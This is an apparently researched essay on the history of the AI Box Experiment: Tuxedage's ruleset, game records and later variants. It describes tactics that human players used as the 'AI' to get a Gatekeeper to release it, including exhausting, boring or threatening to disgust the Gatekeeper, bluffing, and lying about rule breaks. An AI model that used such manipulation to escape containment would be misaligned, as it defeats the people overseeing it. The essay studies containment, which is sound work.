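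All three Gatekeepers praised Tuxedage and said the game was worth the money. Alexei also attributed the victory over SoundLogic to skill. After their own games, Alexei gave Tuxedage an 80% chance of beating the average person, and the anonymous Gatekeeper gave a 90% chance.

Tuxedage was less sure. He wondered whether he had beaten SoundLogic by luck and whether his opponents spoke well of him because they had paid to play. He had given himself a 90% chance of beating Alexei and an 85% chance of beating the anonymous Gatekeeper. If those forecasts were right and the games were independent, he had only a 1.5% chance of losing both. He made the first forecast before the amendment, but he had expected the amendment to make little difference. He was probably overconfident, as he said of the Alexei game.

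He also noted that, unlike Yudkowsky, he had played against people who already believed a real AI could beat them. Before the game, Alexei had put the chance of losing to an oracle AI at 99%, and the anonymous Gatekeeper at 50%. They doubted, however, that a human could do it.

Tuxedage later announced a win against another anonymous Gatekeeper and gave his record as three wins and three losses. He didn't name the rules in the announcement, so this win can't be counted as a win under the Tuxedage ruleset.

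It is also unclear which games make up the total. The losses are presumably those to Leotal, Alexei and the first anonymous Gatekeeper. Two of the wins are the SoundLogic game and the later anonymous game, and the third could be the game in which Tuxedage, as Gatekeeper, persuaded Fjoelsvider to concede. But a comment under the SoundLogic report, apparently by Tuxedage, reports another win as the AI, over Skype against someone called DEA7TH. If that was a separate game, he had three wins as the AI, and the record does not include the Fjoelsvider game.

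## How later players used, altered or passed over the ruleset

After his two losses, Tuxedage wrote that he no longer found the game interesting. He raised his price to $3,000, plus another $3,000 if he won, and hoped nobody would pay it. Any wider use of his ruleset therefore depended on other people, and only two of their reports explicitly mention using it.

### A published win

The first report, pinkgothic's *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (2015), describes a game in which pinkgothic played the AI against Tarwedge. The two had roleplayed together by text for years. Pinkgothic treated the game as another session and expected to lose. Tarwedge put the AI's chances at 0% because he meant to keep it in the box by any means.

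The duty to engage seems to have made little difference, because Tarwedge did much more than reply. For about two hours he asked one question after another, which kept pinkgothic too busy answering to make a case, and he changed the subject when a question didn't suit him. The rules required only the Gatekeeper to reply, as pinkgothic noticed, but pinkgothic answered anyway to stay in character. Tarwedge said afterwards that he had been trying to use up the time and had made a mistake when he started to discuss the AI's release.

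Tarwedge let the AI out after two hours and 32 minutes, having forgotten to check the time. The agreed limit was two and a half hours, and pinkgothic had written beforehand that the AI would lose if it was still in the box at 19:18. Taken literally, that would make Tarwedge the winner, but the ruleset lets play continue for as long as the Gatekeeper keeps talking, and neither player disputed the result.

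The players had also agreed on a setting, in which Tarwedge's character led the project, employed competent people and didn't know whether the AI was friendly. Alexandra Surdina, a colleague of pinkgothic's who reviewed the game as a third party, worried that this might have made Tarwedge trust the AI's makers. She doubted it had decided the outcome and still counted the game as a win, but she and pinkgothic agreed that the rules should supply a neutral setting instead of leaving the choice to the players. Alexei had demanded his amendment because of a similar worry. A fixed setting would have addressed much of that worry without giving the Gatekeeper control of the facts.

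Both players consented to publishing the log. The secrecy rule, as pinkgothic quotes it, allows exceptions if both parties consent, "but especially with the consent of the AI", a phrase missing from Yudkowsky's version. The log is incomplete because pinkgothic forgot to record the channel and Tarwedge's computer was due to restart a little over half an hour before the release. The players reconstructed the missing part from memory. It probably comes from late in the game, where a doubter would most want an exact record.

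One reader responded much as Yudkowsky had predicted, saying they would never have done what Tarwedge did if they were worried about an unfriendly AI. But the same reader thought the log showed very convincingly what would happen with a real one. Another reader still couldn't believe the result but accepted that it seemed real, though they did not accept this about secret games.

### Trying to make the Gatekeeper quit

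Other players tried to win by making the game unbearable. In 2014, Khoth, who had already lost once as the AI, tried to bore the Gatekeeper, Gracefu, into giving up. The attempt failed, but Gracefu concluded "Update the rules" in a post in *Open thread, 30 June 2014- 6 July 2014* (2014).

One reader thought boredom was a legitimate tactic because it might be the biggest threat to a real guard in the long run. Gracefu replied that a real guard could read a book or watch anime, which the game didn't allow, and admitted to coming closer to giving up because there was no second math problem to think about. The reply is convincing, since a colleague could also take over from a real guard on a long shift, while a player must sit still and watch an empty screen without relief.

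It is unclear which rules Khoth and Gracefu used. A ban on doing anything else during the game resembles Tuxedage's duty to engage, and people quoted his ruleset in the later discussion, but neither fact shows that the players had agreed to it.

The same doubt applies to a game played by a LessWrong user called asd, who published the log after losing as the AI. asd had planned to make the game so unpleasant that the Gatekeeper would quit early. A commenter objected that the AI wins only if the Gatekeeper explicitly releases it, and that a Gatekeeper who breaks the rules just invalidates the game. Another replied that the strategy was viable because Tuxedage's rules count an early exit as a win for the AI, but doubted that it would work on LessWrong users.

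The objector had not heard of the ruleset and had a low opinion of the rule. They argued that if the Gatekeeper had left, the game would have shown only that unpleasantness drives people out of conversations, not that anyone can persuade a person to release a dangerous AI.

A plan like asd's makes most sense under a rule like Tuxedage's. But the mention of Tuxedage's ruleset came from a commenter, which is not enough evidence to count the game as a use of it.

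The two remedies from this discussion are a draw and a shutdown option that costs both players money. With a draw, an AI party who expected to lose could still gain by abusing the Gatekeeper until they quit. The shutdown option removes this incentive as long as a shutdown costs the AI party at least as much as an ordinary loss, but it has no effect in a game without stakes.

### Double's bluff

Double agreed to play under the Tuxedage ruleset, without the wager, and built a strategy on the rule that the Gatekeeper must read what the AI sends. Double opened the game by warning the Gatekeeper, DaemonicSigil, that a program would send extremely unpleasant text line by line for two and a half hours. The Gatekeeper would have to read all of it, and only releasing the AI would stop it. The program didn't exist. Double had not wanted to read the material either, and hoped the warning would be enough.

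DaemonicSigil replied "Acknowledged." A second warning was no more effective. Double then tried to get DaemonicSigil to choose a type of unpleasant material, but DaemonicSigil correctly pointed out that the rules didn't require a Gatekeeper to choose. Double responded by announcing that the number of letters in the first word of the next reply would determine the choice. This cleverly used the Gatekeeper's duty to engage, since almost any reply would count as a decision. It didn't help, because Double was unwilling to carry out the threat and eventually forfeited. DaemonicSigil thought the strategy would beat 15% of LessWrong users and 20% of the general population.

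Double considered claiming that the text would cause lasting psychological damage, but left this out for fear of breaking the rule against real-world threats. Double later decided this was a mistake, since the AI party may lie and can therefore lie about having broken the rules. This interpretation would make the restrictions on real-world inducements almost useless, because a false offer of $100 would work as well as a real one on a Gatekeeper who believed it.

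Readers of Double's advertisement had foreseen the problem. The commenter who complained that the AI party had no matching duty to stay engaged also feared that it might bombard the Gatekeeper with insults or graphic descriptions. This commenter thought that forcing a disconnection by any method went against the spirit of the experiment, and was interested in playing only if someone fixed this and also found a way to separate the AI party's statements of fact about the setting from the AI character's lies. Another reader thought that explicitly warning Gatekeepers beforehand would be enough.

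Double didn't reply to the comments, for fear of giving away the strategy, and played without changing these rules. Double found the complaints encouraging and took them as a sign that other people had thought of the idea but lacked the ambition to try it.

After the game, a reader objected that a real guard would turn away and call for the AI to be shut down, whereas artificial rules forced the player to keep engaging. Double agreed that the strategy went against the spirit of the experiment, but had wanted to win, and no rule required players to respect that spirit. Another reader asked why anyone would want a win that gave no evidence about the question the experiment was meant to test, except for "Internet points".

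Double's answer is reasonable for someone who treats the game as a puzzle, and Double had never claimed to be making discoveries about AI safety. But if a Gatekeeper let the AI out to avoid reading something revolting, we would learn very little about whether a guard can always say no, since a real guard could switch off the screen.

### Players who kept to Yudkowsky's rules

Some players knew of Tuxedage and still used the older protocol. One of them, who mentioned him by name, played the AI and lost after two hours and 20 minutes to an anonymous Gatekeeper who behaved like a bureaucracy. The Gatekeeper said the authorities had outlawed a test, or went to check with somebody and came back with another question, so everything took three times as long.

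By the end, the AI had access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and to constant video from people's phones, and its nanobots were in the atmosphere. The player admitted that none of this counted as a release under "Mr. Eliezer's basic rules", so the game seems to have followed the Yudkowsky protocol. The duty to engage would probably not have helped, since slow and evasive replies would still have satisfied it.

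In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, datawitch (2024) describes an exhausting game that was also based on Yudkowsky's rules. Datawitch and the opponent, a housemate called Ra, typed to each other over Discord from separate rooms. They played for no money and did not announce the game on LessWrong beforehand. The post lists both as deviations from the official rules, though Yudkowsky had only recommended a public announcement.

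Datawitch planned to break character if necessary and refuse to release the AI even after admitting that its arguments were right. The rules allowed this plan, and it seemed unbeatable. But the game lasted about four hours, and datawitch gave in long after the point when datawitch could have stopped and claimed victory.

The Gatekeeper, datawitch, lost despite intending to be stubborn and having no duty to consider anything Ra wrote. This was only one game, and Ra knew datawitch well, but it suggests that an AI party can sometimes win without the help of Tuxedage's rules.

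The discussion under the post shows that some later players relied little on Tuxedage's work. One reader suggested, as a new idea, that the Gatekeeper should pay the AI party a sum large enough to matter if the AI gets out, though Tuxedage's opponents had played on those terms in 2013. Double's game seems to have been better known. When another reader asked whether Ra had used a certain loophole, datawitch replied that Ra had not used "the disgust technique from the post", which was probably Double's.

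### Whether a secret log leaves any evidence

The players kept the log secret, and a commenter argued that their report was therefore weak evidence that the release had really happened. Ra might have bribed the Gatekeeper to report a loss, or the Gatekeeper might have pretended to lose so that people would take AI risk more seriously. Even an honest win might have depended on some difference between the game and a real AI's situation. Players who publish a log can still lie, but outsiders might notice.

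As a compromise, the commenter suggested that a trusted third party read the log and publish only a few findings, such as whether the Gatekeeper released the AI because of a bribe or a wish to spread the word. That would tell the public more than Tuxedage's log readers did, since they mainly confirmed that the players had followed the rules. But the motive would be hard to determine from the log, because a Gatekeeper who gave in to help the cause would have no reason to type that.

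datawitch replied with different reasons for secrecy from Yudkowsky's. The conversation contained things that datawitch did not want on LessWrong, and it would have gone differently without the expectation of privacy. Another reader added that publication would give the Gatekeeper a strong incentive to hold out, to avoid being known as the person who let the AI out. These are good reasons not to publish every log, but they don't rule out letting one trusted person read the logs.

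Other readers offered to play as Gatekeeper for large sums. One offered to bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 that no AI party could get out, with a referee from the LessWrong community. He or she predicted that nobody would accept. Such a bet would make faking a loss expensive, unless the players secretly returned the money.

The reports may also be misleading about how often the AI wins. A reader who had won as Gatekeeper wondered how many people never report games that end as they expected. Another described an easy win against a friend in about 2015, which might otherwise never have been mentioned.

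### Variants that favor the Gatekeeper

Tuxedage's changes were meant to help the AI slightly, but others have proposed variants that make its task much harder. In one, apparently suggested by Yudkowsky, the Gatekeeper can win at any moment by typing "AI DESTROYED" and has told friends of a plan to do so at once. The AI party has time for perhaps one sentence. Boring or disgusting the Gatekeeper would therefore be pointless. Yudkowsky had not tried it, but gave himself a decent chance if the stakes were high enough.

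A "hardcore" variant on LessWrong goes further and removes the conversation. The Gatekeeper invents a world and describes what the AI sees there, and the AI party describes what it does. The AI does not know at first that it is in a box. If it finds out and tries to speak to the Gatekeeper, the Gatekeeper answers only if this helps with whatever they are testing, or if the AI has persuaded them to.

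This nearly reverses the duty to engage. The designer assumed that humans are too easy to manipulate to be of any use as guards, and wanted a box that would work anyway. A critic complained that the variant weakened the AI so much that it no longer addressed Yudkowsky's point about containing something smarter than its keepers. The variant tests a different defense, keeping the AI from talking to its guard at all, but it can't show whether a guard who does talk to the AI will hold out.

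### The extent of adoption

Players said they used the Tuxedage ruleset in five games: Tuxedage's own three, one of them with Alexei's amendment, and one each by pinkgothic and Double. Khoth's and asd's games may also have used it, which would make seven. Other games may have gone unreported, but the known reports are a handful of posts on one forum, which is not evidence of wide use.

The game has never had many players, and few people want the harder role of the AI, which limits how far a ruleset can spread. A reader of Tuxedage's report on the SoundLogic game had offered several times to be a Gatekeeper without finding an opponent, and blamed a shortage of people willing to play the AI. Double, who played the AI, received plenty of applications from would-be Gatekeepers.

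No published game from 2025 or 2026, whether between people or involving language models, seems to name the Tuxedage ruleset. In a recreation of the experiment from October 2025, a language model played an investigator who does not know that a superintelligence called Alex wants to get out. In its written reasoning, the model treated the setup as a possible attempt at manipulation. In another exchange from the same project, a model refused to take part, saying that acting out manipulation is not the same as analyzing it. The ruleset's duty to engage would add little to such games, since a language model already processes each message before it answers and does not browse other sites during the game.
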